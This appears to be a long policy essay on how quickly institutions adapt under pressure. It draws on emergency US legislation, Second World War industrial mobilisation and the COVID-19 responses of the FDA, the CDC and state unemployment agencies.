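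A law can also pass quickly because it leaves the difficult work to others. In May 2005 Congress attached the REAL ID Act, which set stricter standards for driving licences, to an emergency military spending bill. The act gave the states three years to comply, but airports did not begin enforcing the standards until May 2025.

### Does deliberation have a minimum length?

The political theorist William Scheuerman and the sociologist Hartmut Rosa think social acceleration is bad for legislatures in particular. In *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004), Scheuerman argues that the designers of liberal constitutions expected legislatures to deliberate slowly about general rules for the future, courts to judge the past, and executives to deal with the present. This division suits a society where general rules stay useful for years. When conditions change quickly, statutes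 go out of date, and legislators pass vague laws that leave the executive to fill in the details.

Rosa explains in *Social Acceleration* (published in German in 2005) why legislatures can't simply speed up. People have to realise that they share an interest, organise, hear the other side and bargain. Better communications shorten this process only a little, and it takes longer as societies become more diverse and decisions have wider effects. Meanwhile, the time available for each decision shrinks. Decisions therefore move to bodies that can skip these steps, such as executives, courts and private firms.

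Congress passed a banking law in a day by voting without deliberating, so deliberation does not set a strict minimum on how fast it can act. Some of the thinking had happened beforehand, among Hoover's officials in 1933 and in the 1995 debate over wiretaps. Other scrutiny came much later. Congress did not thoroughly revise the 1933 Act's peacetime powers for 44 years, and the appeals court ruled on phone records fourteen years after the PATRIOT Act. The argument that deliberation takes a minimum time therefore holds up better as a claim about the quality-adjusted lag. These cases also suggest that legislatures will find it harder to act quickly on an unfamiliar technology, because they will have fewer old drafts and debates to use.

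The evidence for a shift of power to the executive is mixed. The strongest case is the rescue of the carmakers. In late 2008 Congress didn't pass the rescue law the White House had asked for, so the Treasury used money from the October Act, treating the carmakers as "financial institutions". Posner and Vermeule think such transfers of power are practically inevitable in a serious crisis, because legislators are too uncertain, and under too much public pressure, to do anything else.

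But Congress kept more control than this suggests. It rejected one version of the 2008 bill, and it put expiry dates on parts of the PATRIOT Act although the administration tried to remove them. In the CARES Act it gave the Treasury broad discretion over loans to large firms but set the household payments itself, at up to $1,200 per adult. Posner and Vermeule point out that President George W. Bush claimed less power of his own in 2008 than in 2001, which they attribute mainly to his loss of popularity and credibility. The 2008 law took less than half as long as the PATRIOT Act, so the faster process did not lead him to claim more power.

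### Agreeing in advance

One reply to Scheuerman and Rosa is that legislators can deliberate before the emergency. In calm times, they can pass a law that lets the executive act at once, with their consent, under conditions they have chosen. The law can also make those powers expire unless the legislature renews them.

Menon (2026), in *Clarity Before Crisis*, argues that Congress should specify the triggers, permitted tools and duration of emergency financial powers before a crisis. The day after Lehman's bankruptcy, the Federal Reserve offered the insurer AIG $85 billion under a Depression-era law that allowed such loans in "unusual and exigent circumstances". The Fed didn't need a new law, but the old one didn't define those words, and the government also took 79.9% of the company. Menon's models include the Stafford Act, which lists types of disaster from hurricanes to droughts, and the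 Defense Production Act, which requires the president to make four findings before controlling the civilian distribution of a material. Menon accepts that regulators would lose the power to act when no trigger applied. In return, they could act with less fear that a court would later overrule them.

Precise wording may restrain an executive less than Menon hopes. The Stafford Act's list of disasters doesn't mention disease, yet in 2020 President Donald Trump used the act to declare COVID-19 a major disaster in every state. Officials can also interpret numerical limits loosely. Posner and Vermeule report that in 2009 officials read a law limiting the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's exposure to $30 billion as allowing it to insure up to $850 billion of assets, reasoning that it could always cover its losses by charging banks higher fees. Drafting laws in advance also requires foreseeing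 roughly what the emergency will be, which is easier for bank runs and hurricanes than for a new technology.

Expiry dates have a mixed record too. The PATRIOT Act set them for only some of its new surveillance powers, and in 2006 Congress made most of those powers permanent. It gave three powers new expiry dates, which it extended several times before letting all three lapse in 2020. In 2015 it also narrowed one of the three to end the bulk collection of phone records. The CARES Act's extra $600 a week for the unemployed ended on schedule in July 2020, when about one worker in ten was still out of work. Temporary spending may be easier to end than temporary powers because continuing it requires Congress to find more money, but with so few cases this is only a guess.

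### Failed bills and repeated emergencies

Like the historical records, a list of emergency laws leaves out failures such as the carmaker bill and Lieberman's 1995 proposal, so it makes legislatures look faster than they are. Some successful bills were also slow, so a shock and a shortened procedure are evidently not enough to make a law quick. Congress took 371 days after the Oklahoma City bombing to pass an anti-terrorism law, even though the Senate skipped the committee stage then too.

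A single emergency is also weak evidence of how a legislature would cope with a continuous series of them. Jones and Baumgartner argue that political leaders deal with issues more or less one at a time. If each emergency law occupied them for 14 to 45 days, as the three most recent did, Congress could pass eight to 26 a year and do almost nothing else. This crude estimate of its maximum capacity ignores the work of correcting earlier laws.

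Attention can also fade while the problem continues. Congress passed three coronavirus laws in March 2020 and another on 24 April. In May the House passed another large relief bill, but the Senate never took it up. The next major package became law on 27 December, when more Americans were dying of COVID-19 each day than at the spring peak.

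## Wartime mobilisation: production under extreme demand

The Second World War put American factories, and the agencies directing them, under pressure for almost four years, compared with the few weeks of pressure a legislature faces when passing an emergency law. In that time government purchases rose from 9% of national output to 44%. When President Franklin Roosevelt called for 50,000 aircraft in May 1940, most people thought the goal almost impossible. Factories built about 6,000 military aircraft that year, 19,000 in 1941, 48,000 in 1942, 86,000 in 1943 and 96,000 in 1944.

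Shipyards sped up too. Liberty ships were plain cargo vessels that many yards built to one standard design. The first, the Patrick Henry, took 244 days from keel-laying in April 1941 to delivery at the end of December. In November 1942 yards delivered 68 Liberty ships after an average of 56 days, ten days fewer than the month before, according to Northern Advocate's *Shipbuilding Record* (1942). Maritime Reporter (2014) gives an average of 42 days by the middle of the war. As a publicity stunt, one yard assembled the Robert E. Peary in under five days, then spent three more fitting it out.

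These times exaggerate the change a little because they are measured from the laying of the keel. Yards learned to weld large sections together before then, so some of the work was no longer counted.

### How the government compressed production

The government began by guaranteeing demand, as it later did for vaccines in Operation Warp Speed. Under most aircraft contracts, it repaid the manufacturer's audited costs and added a fixed fee for each plane, so a firm could expand without risking a loss. The government also paid for factories. In 1941 it owned manufacturing plant and equipment worth about 8% of what private firms owned, and by 1944 this had risen to about 50%.

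Before the war, aircraft firms had built each order to the customer's specifications. The Army now agreed to accept standard models straight from the production line and alter them at separate centres. Officials gave war work first claim on materials, and Time reported that for a year nobody in America made a new civilian car, refrigerator or alarm clock. Congress let the Army and Navy negotiate contracts without competitive bidding, which had slowed purchases in peacetime.

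Some of this speed was expensive, as the theory of time compression diseconomies predicts. Contracts that reimburse all of a firm's costs give it little reason to economise, and one wartime planner blamed them for much of the waste of labour. Another report found that makers of aircraft engines turned 73% of their steel into scrap.

### How much preparation came first

The war economy reached its peak just under two years after Pearl Harbor in December 1941, or three and a half years after Roosevelt's call in May 1940. The economic historian Alexander Field prefers to count from Pearl Harbor. According to his *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (2025), only one in twelve of the war's roughly 300,000 aircraft existed by then, and barely 5% of the defence spending had taken place.

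Spending and finished planes are poor measures of preparation because designs and factories have to come first. By December 1941, Britain and France had already paid for some American aircraft plants, and the main heavy bombers of the next two years were already flying. New floor space in the aircraft industry typically came into use about nine months after a firm paid for it, so the decision to build a plant that opened in the summer of 1942 probably came before Pearl Harbor.

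The country may also have had spare capacity. Gropman, in *Industrial Mobilization*, counts five million Americans out of work at the end of 1941, but other economists say the economy was close to full employment by then.

Written plans seem to have helped much less. The Army had been drafting plans for mobilising industry since 1922. Roosevelt didn't use the last one, an 18-page plan from 1939, partly because the plans gave military officers so much control over the economy. An Army college had taught the subject to about 1,000 officers by Pearl Harbor, but its graduates made up at most 2% of the Army's wartime procurement staff. Naval History and Heritage Command traces the economic victory to the planning that began in 1920. Gropman's less favourable view of the planning seems closer to the truth, given that the government set the final plan aside.

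### Does pressure itself make factories better?

Engineers had known since the 1930s that the labour needed for each aircraft falls as a plant builds more of them. But the government may have sent its orders to plants that were already productive, so this pattern doesn't show that heavy demand makes plants more productive. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023) found a clear sign of such selection in that production lines with more accumulated output had also been more productive during the previous year.

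To get around the problem, he used monthly reports on 83 models of aircraft that 61 plants had to send to the Army. For each model at each plant, the reports gave the hours of labour in the last plane delivered that month. They also recorded how much floor space the plant was using, which served as a measure of its capital.

He then looked for changes in demand that were unrelated to how well a particular plant was run. He sorted aircraft into six broad types, such as bombers, fighters and trainers, and predicted a fighter plant's orders from the number of fighters that all the other plants made in the same month. Commanders decided how many fighters they wanted mainly for military reasons. In August 1943, for example, 60 of 376 bombers were lost in a raid on the German city of Schweinfurt, which lay beyond the range of fighter escorts. The losses strengthened the case for more long-range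 fighters, and this would have affected well-run and badly run fighter plants alike.

On average, a 1% increase in demand raised a plant's productivity by about a third of a percent within a year. If that held for much larger changes, doubling a plant's orders would raise its productivity by about 26%, and the plant would still need almost 60% more labour and floor space. The response is less than proportional, as it was for Argentine shops.

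Extra demand raised productivity more in plants that were already busy. Ilzetzki split plants by how much of the week they were using their equipment early in the war. In the busier half, an extra 1% of demand raised output per unit of labour and capital by roughly 0.4%, compared with 0.2% in the rest. He argues that a plant already working through the night cannot meet a new order by adding a night shift, so it has to find a better method.

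Better production methods often existed before they were adopted. Carmakers had used assembly lines for decades, but aircraft firms still built planes largely by hand because peacetime orders were too small to repay the cost of changing. Ilzetzki searched newspapers and company reports and found that nearly half of the aircraft plants had introduced some form of mass production by the end of the war. Plants that had built more aircraft were more likely to do so, but only if they were already busy when the war began. Only the busy plants responded to new orders by sending more work to smaller workshops.

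Wartime production is the best evidence that pressure itself speeds adaptation. Hospital staff hurried and then tired, but productivity in the typical aircraft plant kept rising even as equipment and workers were used less intensively. Use of equipment peaked at 52% of round-the-clock working at the end of 1942 and then fell, and the average working week fell from nearly 50 hours to about 45. Factory managers had months to respond, which was long enough to reorganise the work, while a crowded ward has only days.

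The comparison between busy and less busy plants is weaker than the main result because plants were not randomly assigned to be busy. The busy ones were older, for instance, although adjusting for age made the difference slightly larger. They gained more productivity from each extra order, but they didn't become more productive overall than the others between 1943 and 1945. Since even the less busy plants were working hard by peacetime standards, the study can't show how an organisation with ample spare capacity would respond.

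### Cracked ships and falling productivity

Economists long treated the Liberty ships as a textbook case of learning from experience. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Thompson (2001) used wartime records of the yards' investment and the ships' quality to re-examine this view. He found that a large part of the gain in output per worker came from new equipment rather than learning. He also found evidence that yards had achieved some of the gain by lowering quality.

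Many Liberty hulls developed cracks, and a few ships broke in two. The John P. Gaines broke apart in the North Pacific in November 1943, and ten people died. Poor welding by rushed and inexperienced workers was one cause, but the steel also became brittle in cold water, and a crack could run right through a welded hull where a riveted joint might have stopped it. Engineers had to reinforce ships that were already in service. A quality-adjusted lag would include that work, so it would have fallen by less than the time to delivery did. Trading quality for speed was probably still worthwhile while submarines were sinking ships faster than the Allies could replace them, but it would be much less attractive to a safety regulator.

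Field raises a broader objection in *The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization for the Second World War* (2022), arguing that productivity in American manufacturing fell during the war. *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (Field, 2023) puts the fall in output per unit of labour and capital at 5.1% a year between 1941 and 1945, or almost a fifth in all. Factories had to switch from goods they knew well to unfamiliar ones. Materials ran short, so firms hoarded them and production lines stood idle. *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II* describes how Japan had cut off almost all of America's natural rubber supply by April 1942.

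Field's findings seem to contradict Ilzetzki's because the two measure different things. Ilzetzki compares each production line with other lines in the same month, and treats every major design change as the start of a new model. His method therefore excludes losses that hit all plants at once and losses from switching models. Field counts both, across all of manufacturing.

He gives the example of an economy that makes only heavy bombers. It builds B-24s at falling cost, then stops and retools to build the larger B-29, which is very expensive at first but also gets cheaper. Costs would be falling in almost any month, yet productivity might be lower at the end than at the beginning, depending on what a B-29 was worth. On average, a B-29 cost about three times as much as a B-24. If it was as useful as three B-24s, the switch lost nothing, but if it was only as useful as two, each dollar bought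 a third less.

Munitions made up roughly 40% of manufacturing output in 1944 and had no market price, because the government was the only buyer, so wartime productivity figures are quite uncertain. Field relies more on a comparison of 1941 with 1948, when most goods had market prices, and finds that productivity fell 1.4% a year. Leftover war plants may explain part of that fall. Government-owned plant and equipment still added about 32% to manufacturing capital in 1948, and firms had much less use for tools designed to make weapons. Counting this capital lowers measured productivity, but that isn't evidence that factories failed to learn during the war.

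Both findings can be right. Together they suggest that pressure made plants better at each task, but that constant changes of task did the economy a lot of harm.

### The feasibility dispute of 1942

Military planners tended to order whatever they thought they needed to win. In 1942 a few economists worked out how much the country could make and persuaded the government to order less. It is a rare case of officials setting a pace based on measured capacity.

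The War Production Board, which directed the industrial effort, set up a small Planning Committee that February. The economist Robert Nathan chaired it, and Simon Kuznets, a pioneer of national income statistics, led its research. The Civilian Production Administration's *Minutes of the Planning Committee of the War Production Board* (1946) records the argument almost week by week.

At its first meeting, on 20 February, the committee considered an estimate, based on national income, that the country could produce about $40 billion of munitions and war construction in 1942 and $60 billion in 1943. The plans for 1942 had grown from $35 billion in December to $47 billion. Donald Nelson, the Board's chairman, decided to aim for $47 billion anyway. From March the committee urged him to bring the goals into line with capacity.

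By September the goal for 1942 was about $55 billion, and Kuznets expected output of $45 billion to $47 billion. The goal for 1943, including work left over from 1942, was $97 billion, but he thought $75 billion to $80 billion was possible.

The committee argued that trying to meet such a goal could itself do harm. Suppose a tank needs one hull and one engine, each of which takes a tonne of steel, and there are 160 tonnes. A sensible plan would be to make 80 tanks. If the Army orders 100, and hulls are easier to make, factories may produce 100 hulls and 60 engines, leaving the country with 60 tanks and 40 useless hulls. The committee feared the same result on a national scale, with factories without workers and finished weapons without ships to carry them. It pointed out that production was already well ahead of schedule for some easy items and well behind for many hard ones.

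The committee accepted that high targets encourage effort and help to displace civilian production. It thought they would do no harm if somebody controlled production closely enough to keep all the parts in balance. But nobody did, because the goals were the separate demands of each service added together.

General Brehon Somervell, who ran Army supply, was furious. *Jim Lacey. Keep From All Thoughtful Men*, a Hoover Institution review of a history of the dispute, reports that he called the data unreliable and the differences too small to justify changing the goals. He trusted the president and soldiers who knew something about production more than a board of "economists and statisticians", and he recommended hiding the report from thoughtful men.

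The Board discussed the matter on 6 and 13 October. Somervell admitted that the 1942 goals would probably be met about three months late. Kuznets proposed a limit of $75 billion for 1943. The aircraft and merchant ship targets, which Roosevelt had set personally, would cost about $49 billion together with aid to allies. Without cuts to these, everything else would have to shrink from $48 billion to $26 billion. On 13 October the Board resolved that the programme "cannot be achieved" and decided to ask the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, to review it. Nelson suggested moving some deliveries into 1944. Kuznets had expected this to work as well as cutting the goals and to meet less opposition.

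In late November the Joint Chiefs reduced the 1943 programme from $92.9 billion to $80.1 billion, a cut of 14%. The economists had won most of what they wanted, but the Civilian Production Administration's minutes show that Kuznets had reservations. The largest cuts fell on equipment for the ground army, while targets for the items that were hardest to produce barely changed. The target for merchant ships rose. The Joint Chiefs still wanted 107,000 aircraft in 1943. Some committee members doubted this was possible, and factories built about 86,000.

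The reduction also affected strategy. *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II* (2001) links the dispute to a key decision about how large those forces would be. The economists' figures also implied that the Allies could not invade western Europe before 1944. The figures were probably not the only reason for that delay, since the Allies had already decided in July 1942 to invade North Africa first.

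The committee's reasoning about unfinished products is convincing, but nobody can say how much the cut raised output, because we don't know what the United States would have produced under the higher goals.

The committee's estimate of capacity for 1943 also rose, from $60 billion in February to at least $75 billion in September. Some of the increase may reflect higher prices or better data, but a limit fixed in February would have been at least a fifth too low by the autumn. Kuznets wanted the goals reviewed at least every quarter. He and Nathan had doubted that the country could meet Roosevelt's call for 50,000 planes, but it built almost twice that number in 1944 alone.

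### The mobilisation that came too late

The United States mobilised more slowly for the First World War than its production experience might have suggested. It entered the war in April 1917, after 32 months in which its factories had filled large orders for Britain and France. But the American troops who fought relied largely on French and British munitions, according to Gropman, and *Acquisition in World War II* notes that few American weapons or tanks reached the battlefield in time.

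The railways were a case of overload. Throughout 1917 the companies were confident that they could cope by cooperating voluntarily. But ships could not take freight away from the eastern ports as fast as trains delivered it, so loaded wagons waited there for weeks and other shippers ran short of wagons. Officials made things worse by giving so many shipments priority that priority meant little. The government took over the railways at the end of December. Nathan's committee cited this failure in 1942, when it warned that the railways would again need firm direction.

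The United States is usually said to have mobilised badly in the First World War and well in the Second, but some of the difference is in how long its factories had. The First World War ended only 19 months after America joined it. In the Second, 19 months after Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes was the time of Pearl Harbor, when factories had built a twelfth of the aircraft they would eventually build. If the war had ended then, that mobilisation would look like a failure too.

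### From aircraft to rules

Even in the Second World War, the institutions in charge adapted more slowly than the factories. The government set up its first agency to study mobilisation in August 1939 and the last of its supervising agencies 45 months later, in May 1943. Gropman counts four agencies that failed before Pearl Harbor alone. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) describes the standard story, in which mobilisation started badly because the War Production Board had too little authority and used poor methods. The Controlled Materials Plan, a system for matching metals to production schedules, did not begin to guide allocations until the second quarter of 1943. That was too late to explain most of the growth in output, which peaked that November.

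Officials were also slow to stop production. In September 1942 Nathan's committee complained that factories were still making weapons that combat had shown to be out of date, because contracts, schedules and material allocations all took time to change. These institutions were under much more pressure than a peacetime regulator, and almost everyone in them agreed on the aim.

A regulator facing an unfamiliar technology has a harder job than a wartime aircraft plant did. The plant built a finished design hundreds of times, and its managers could count the labour hours each plane took and see within weeks whether a new method worked. An agency may write a particular rule only once, and people may disagree for years about what the rule is for, let alone whether it succeeded.

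The aircraft plants also borrowed their most important improvement from another industry. Some regulatory work could improve in the same way. For example, an overloaded agency could hire outside laboratories to do its testing, as busy aircraft plants sent work to smaller workshops. Pressure might well speed that up, but it is much less clear that it helps when no other industry has already worked out what to do.

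In Field's bomber example, a plant's gains came from making the same model repeatedly, and much of what it learned lost its value when the model changed. Similarly, if a technology changes every few months, its regulators may spend most of their time at the slow and expensive start of each new task.

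## COVID-19: one shock, several institutions

COVID-19 hit American institutions at about the same time in early 2020, and they coped very differently. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised a vaccine eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, although a new vaccine usually takes about ten years. State unemployment offices, which had been paying benefits since the 1930s, made millions of people wait a month or more for their money. Both faced a virus spreading at the same speed, so that alone can't explain the difference.

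### How the vaccine came so quickly

Pfizer and BioNTech applied to the FDA for emergency authorisation for their COVID-19 vaccine on 20 November 2020, and the FDA granted it on 11 December. It gave full approval on 23 August 2021.

| Step | Usual time | Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Development, from first research to permission for use | About ten years (four for mumps, the previous record) | Eleven months |
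| FDA review | Eight to twelve months | 21 days for emergency use, and later 97 days for full approval |
| Safety follow-up before the FDA decides | At least six months | About two months for emergency use |

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes the usual process in *Operation Warp Speed* (2021). Companies test a vaccine for safety in fewer than a hundred people (phase 1), then in up to a few hundred (phase 2), and finally in thousands to see whether it works (phase 3). Each phase costs more than the last, so companies usually wait for the results of one phase before paying for the next. Much of the ten years therefore comes from running the phases in sequence to avoid paying for further tests of a vaccine that will fail.

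In 2020 vaccine companies overlapped steps that they had previously taken one after another. Every company with a vaccine in phase 3 by January 2021 had started that phase before finishing phase 1. Companies also began large-scale manufacture before they knew whether their vaccines worked. Reviews were faster too. One company reviewed its phase 2 data in three weeks, a task that might normally have taken six months. The FDA used rolling review, examining data as companies sent them instead of waiting for a complete application.

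These steps saved time by risking money, and the US government took on much of the risk through Operation Warp Speed, announced in May 2020. The programme backed six vaccines and committed about $13 billion by the end of the year. Pfizer took none of this money for development, but in July the government agreed to pay it $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if the FDA authorised the vaccine. Its partner, BioNTech, also had public funding from Germany.

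The spread of the virus shortened the trials too. A vaccine trial can't measure efficacy until enough participants have fallen ill. Pfizer's trial enrolled about 44,000 people and reached its main result after 170 cases, 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccinated group, which gives an efficacy of 95% (1 − 8/162). American infections were surging that autumn. At half the infection rate, the trial would have taken roughly twice as long to reach 170 cases. The faster-growing problem produced evidence sooner without anyone working harder, which makes this an unusually clear example of an endogenous lag.

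Some of the vaccine work was already complete when the pandemic began. Scientists studying two earlier coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, had identified the surface spike protein as the part a vaccine should target. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed how to alter messenger RNA (mRNA), the molecule that carries the vaccine's instructions into cells, so that it provoked less inflammation. In 2017 another group published a way to hold a coronavirus spike in the shape the immune system needs to recognize. All six companies in Operation Warp Speed told GAO that earlier work with their type of vaccine had helped. One already had more than ten animal safety studies from earlier work and decided it didn't need new ones for COVID-19.

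The mRNA vaccines took over fifteen years, counting from 2005. The eleven months are a fair guide to how long another vaccine might take when the target and the technology are both ready, but they are of little use for a disease like HIV, which scientists had known about for almost forty years by 2020 without finding a vaccine.

Companies and the FDA also postponed some work. The FDA usually expects at least six months of safety data after the last dose, but it authorised the first two vaccines with a median of two months. The early trials left out children and pregnant women. One company skipped the search for the smallest effective dose, accepting that it might use more vaccine per person than necessary.

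The shorter follow-up probably missed less than it seems. After the rollout, doctors reported about 11 severe allergic reactions per million doses of the Pfizer vaccine, mostly within fifteen minutes. Trial participants received roughly 44,000 doses, so at that rate one would expect about half a case. Watching the same people for another four months would not have helped, because only vaccinating many more people could reveal a reaction that rare.

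Production adapted more slowly than research. Operation Warp Speed aimed to produce 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. By the end of that month, companies had released 63.7 million. Factories that could fill vials were scarce, and one manufacturer waited four to twelve weeks for materials that had previously shipped within a week. Some American adults were not eligible for a vaccine until April 2021, so the adaptation lag was closer to fifteen months than eleven.

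### The first test, and tests without review

Testing got off to a much worse start. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) usually makes the first American test for a new disease. It sent the FDA a complete application on 3 February 2020 and received authorisation the next day. By 12 February, 26 public health laboratories had found that part of the test kit didn't work properly.

In *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022), the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) describes how long the FDA took to understand the problem. Its officials assumed that dozens of public laboratories were testing, until the CDC told them on 21 February that only seven were. On 26 February the FDA allowed laboratories to leave out the test component that had caused most of the trouble. No developer other than the CDC had an authorised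 test until 29 February.

The inspector general examined the cause in *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023). The CDC had given the job of making the test kit to a research laboratory with two or three scientists and an annual budget of $200,000 to $300,000. It had no written procedures for making a test kit, so the lead scientist had to write them while making one. The scientist asked for about 20 more people and got about 13, some part-time.

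The laboratory also needed artificial viral material to check the kit. Outside manufacturers couldn't start for at least two weeks, so it pressed another CDC laboratory, which was also making the kit's ingredients, to produce the material. The CDC normally keeps these jobs apart because a trace of viral material can contaminate a test. The CDC then shipped kits before finishing its quality checks. An FDA official who visited concluded that contamination had caused the fault. The CDC's own investigators couldn't determine whether the cause was contamination or some other error in the process.

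The CDC still had a working test kit within two months of the genome's publication, faster than it had produced kits for earlier diseases. But the virus was spreading so fast that a few weeks' delay mattered a great deal. The shortcut also probably lost more time than it saved, since waiting two weeks for an outside supplier would have been quicker than sending out faulty kits and replacing them.

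The FDA responded by allowing other tests. From 29 February, qualified laboratories could use their own tests before the FDA had reviewed them. On 16 March it relaxed the rules further for antibody tests, which look for signs of past infection. Companies could sell these without applying for authorisation if they checked the tests themselves, notified the FDA and gave users certain information.

Fierce Biotech's *FDA leaders recount flaws* reports that within two weeks, 37 manufacturers had told the FDA that they planned to sell antibody tests, and that by the end of April the number was 164. Some tests performed badly, and some companies falsely advertised theirs as FDA-approved or as able to detect a current infection. On 4 May, when only twelve antibody tests had authorisation, the FDA told manufacturers to apply for it within ten business days. By November it had removed 167 tests from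 its list of those allowed on the market.

Two FDA officials, Shah and Shuren, pointed out in *Insight into FDA's Revised Policy on Antibody Tests* that even a good antibody test could mislead people at that stage. Suppose 50 people in a town of 1,000 have had the virus, and a test is right 95% of the time, both for them and for everyone else. It will correctly identify about 48 of the 50, but it will also wrongly identify about 48 of the other 950, so half the people who test positive won't have had the virus.

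Shah and Shuren defended the March policy on the day they tightened it, arguing that early access had been worth the risk but that the balance of benefits and risks had since changed. In 2021 Shuren and a colleague called the policy "flawed". The later view seems right, because the FDA could have required an application within a few weeks, as it already did for tests that detect a current infection.

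That requirement did not guarantee quick correction, though. The FDA examined 125 applications from laboratories that had developed their own diagnostic tests and found design or validation problems in 82. GAO's *COVID-19* (2022) reported that 370 tests were still in use without FDA review in September 2021. The FDA began to phase out the practice of letting tests be used without review only that November, more than twenty months after the practice started, and had never set conditions for ending it.

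The FDA staff who reviewed diagnostic tests had far more work than they could handle. They normally dealt with about 100 applications a year, but from March 2020 they received more than 100 a month. They accepted every application, and one lead reviewer estimated that 80% needed revision. The FDA caused some of this itself by repeatedly changing its instructions. It revised one application template six times by the end of May, and some developers had to repeat experiments to meet the new version.

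The FDA still authorised 320 COVID-19 tests in the first year, compared with 17 in the first year of the 2009 influenza pandemic. But GAO's running totals rose by 55 in April 2020 and by only ten in January 2021, when applications were still arriving at more than 100 a month. This looks a bit like the distracted agency described earlier, whose output falls as its backlog grows. A less worrying explanation is that from May 2020 the FDA deliberately set aside tests that would add little, such as those that could process only a few samples.

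### A drug authorised in a day

On 28 March 2020 a federal agency that develops emergency medicines asked the FDA to authorise two old malaria drugs, hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine, for COVID-19 patients in hospital. The FDA agreed the same day. It withdrew the authorisation on 15 June, after 79 days.

In a memorandum explaining the withdrawal, the FDA (2020) listed the evidence it had used in March. The drugs had acted against the virus in laboratory dishes. A brief Chinese report on 100 patients described improvement but didn't specify the comparison group's treatment, and a French study of 20 patients was not randomised. Doctors were already prescribing the drugs widely, and the risks were familiar from years of use against malaria, lupus and arthritis. The authorisation covered only patients who couldn't join a clinical trial.

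By June the evidence was much better. A randomised trial of 150 patients had found that those who took hydroxychloroquine cleared the virus no sooner, and a much larger trial found no effect on deaths. FDA pharmacologists also re-examined the laboratory studies and concluded that the authorised doses would probably leave too little of the drug in the lungs to stop the virus, and that a dose large enough to work would be too toxic. That calculation used mostly old information, so the FDA could perhaps have made it in March if it had taken more than a day to decide.

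The FDA used the same emergency power for the vaccines but asked for large randomised trials first. The basic legal test in both cases was whether it was reasonable to believe that the product might be effective and that its benefits outweighed its risks. So a statute that permits quick decisions doesn't determine how good they will be.

### Unemployment offices under a flood of claims

In the United States, 53 state and territorial agencies pay unemployment benefits under federal rules. New claims rose from a little over 200,000 a week in early March 2020 to more than six million at the end of the month. Under the CARES Act, the agencies then also had to add $600 to each weekly payment, extend benefits for people who had used up their entitlement, and run a new programme, Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, for the self-employed and others who didn't normally qualify.

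The Los Angeles Times' *Report chronicles missteps by state unemployment agencies* (2021) says that most states needed more than 30 days to start the expanded benefits. California took 32 days to set up the new programme and 61 days to extend existing benefits, although the extension sounds like the easier task. CBS News, citing a federal audit, reported that people claiming under the new programme waited an average of 38 days for their first payment.

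Regular claims were also paid late. GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* compares states with a Labor Department standard of making 87% of first payments within 21 days. In the summer of 2020, states made only about half of first payments on time, and in June 2021 NECN reported that 38% were still late. The Labor Department Office of Inspector General found that 48 of the 53 agencies failed to pay regular claims on time during the year after the CARES Act. At least 6.2 million people waited a month or more.

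Old computers and staff shortages caused much of the delay. Congress had chosen a flat $600 partly to suit the slowest institutions, the state systems, many of which couldn't calculate a percentage of each person's former wages. The simpler rule got money out sooner, but it paid many low-wage workers more than they had earned in their jobs.

The other weakness was fraud. At first, people could claim under the new programme by declaring that they qualified, without sending proof. GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2023), a later report with the same main title, estimated from a sample of payments that fraud cost between $100 billion and $135 billion from April 2020 to May 2023, or 11% to 15% of all the benefits paid. Government Executive's *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says* (2023) reports that Labor Department officials objected that GAO's model probably overestimated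 the fraud, but didn't dispute that there had been a lot of it.

For years, nobody knew even roughly how much had been lost to fraud. Earlier in 2023, GAO had put the total at more than $60 billion. According to MeriTalk, states had identified only $5.3 billion in fraudulent payments and recovered about $1.2 billion. Since most of the money is gone, the quality-adjusted lag for this programme may never end.

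Fraud also slowed honest claims. In September 2020 California stopped accepting new claims for two weeks while it installed a system for checking identities and tried to reduce its backlog.

The agencies' capacity grew, though much less than demand, so "breakdown" is a slightly harsh word for all this. They paid out about $900 billion over three years, and in the four states the inspector general examined closely, 86% of claimants under the new programme got their money within 30 days. New claims were still several times their normal level in the summer of 2020, so even though the states paid late half the time, they were probably making more on-time payments than before the pandemic.

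### What separated the successes from the failures

The cases differ in how much preparation came first, how much money was available, how clearly anyone could measure success, and how many offices had to act.

| Case | Preparation | Money | Measure of success | Who had to act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | Years of mRNA and coronavirus research | About $13 billion by the end of 2020 | Illness in large randomised trials | Six companies and the FDA | Authorisation in eleven months |
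| First CDC test | No written procedures for making a kit | A very small laboratory budget | Right answers on known samples | Several CDC laboratories and the FDA | Faulty kits for most of February 2020 |
| Antibody tests | No system for independent checks | Too few FDA reviewers | Right answers on known samples, but checked late | The FDA and 164 manufacturers | Policy reversed after seven weeks |
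| Hydroxychloroquine | An old drug with known risks | Little needed | Deaths in randomised trials, known only by June | Two federal agencies | Authorisation withdrawn after 79 days |
| Unemployment insurance | An old programme with old computers | About $900 billion, mostly for benefits | Speed and accuracy, which conflicted | 53 agencies | Late payments and large-scale fraud |

Success seems to depend on whether money can buy whatever is holding up the work. Operation Warp Speed could pay for factories in advance. Unemployment offices received hundreds of billions to hand out, but no sum would have given them new computers and trained staff by April 2020. The amount spent doesn't separate the successes from the failures, since by far the most expensive case went badly.

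Unemployment benefits were slow partly because each state had to change its own system. Involving fewer offices makes a decision faster but not better. Only two agencies had to decide on hydroxychloroquine, and they made the wrong decision in a day.

A clear measure of success seems mainly to help people discover mistakes sooner. Public laboratories tested the CDC kits on samples with known answers, so they noticed the fault within days. The antibody policy lasted seven weeks, and the hydroxychloroquine authorisation lasted eleven. Estimating the fraud took more than three years. The vaccine developers had a good measure of success, so their trials could catch failures before anyone used the vaccines widely.

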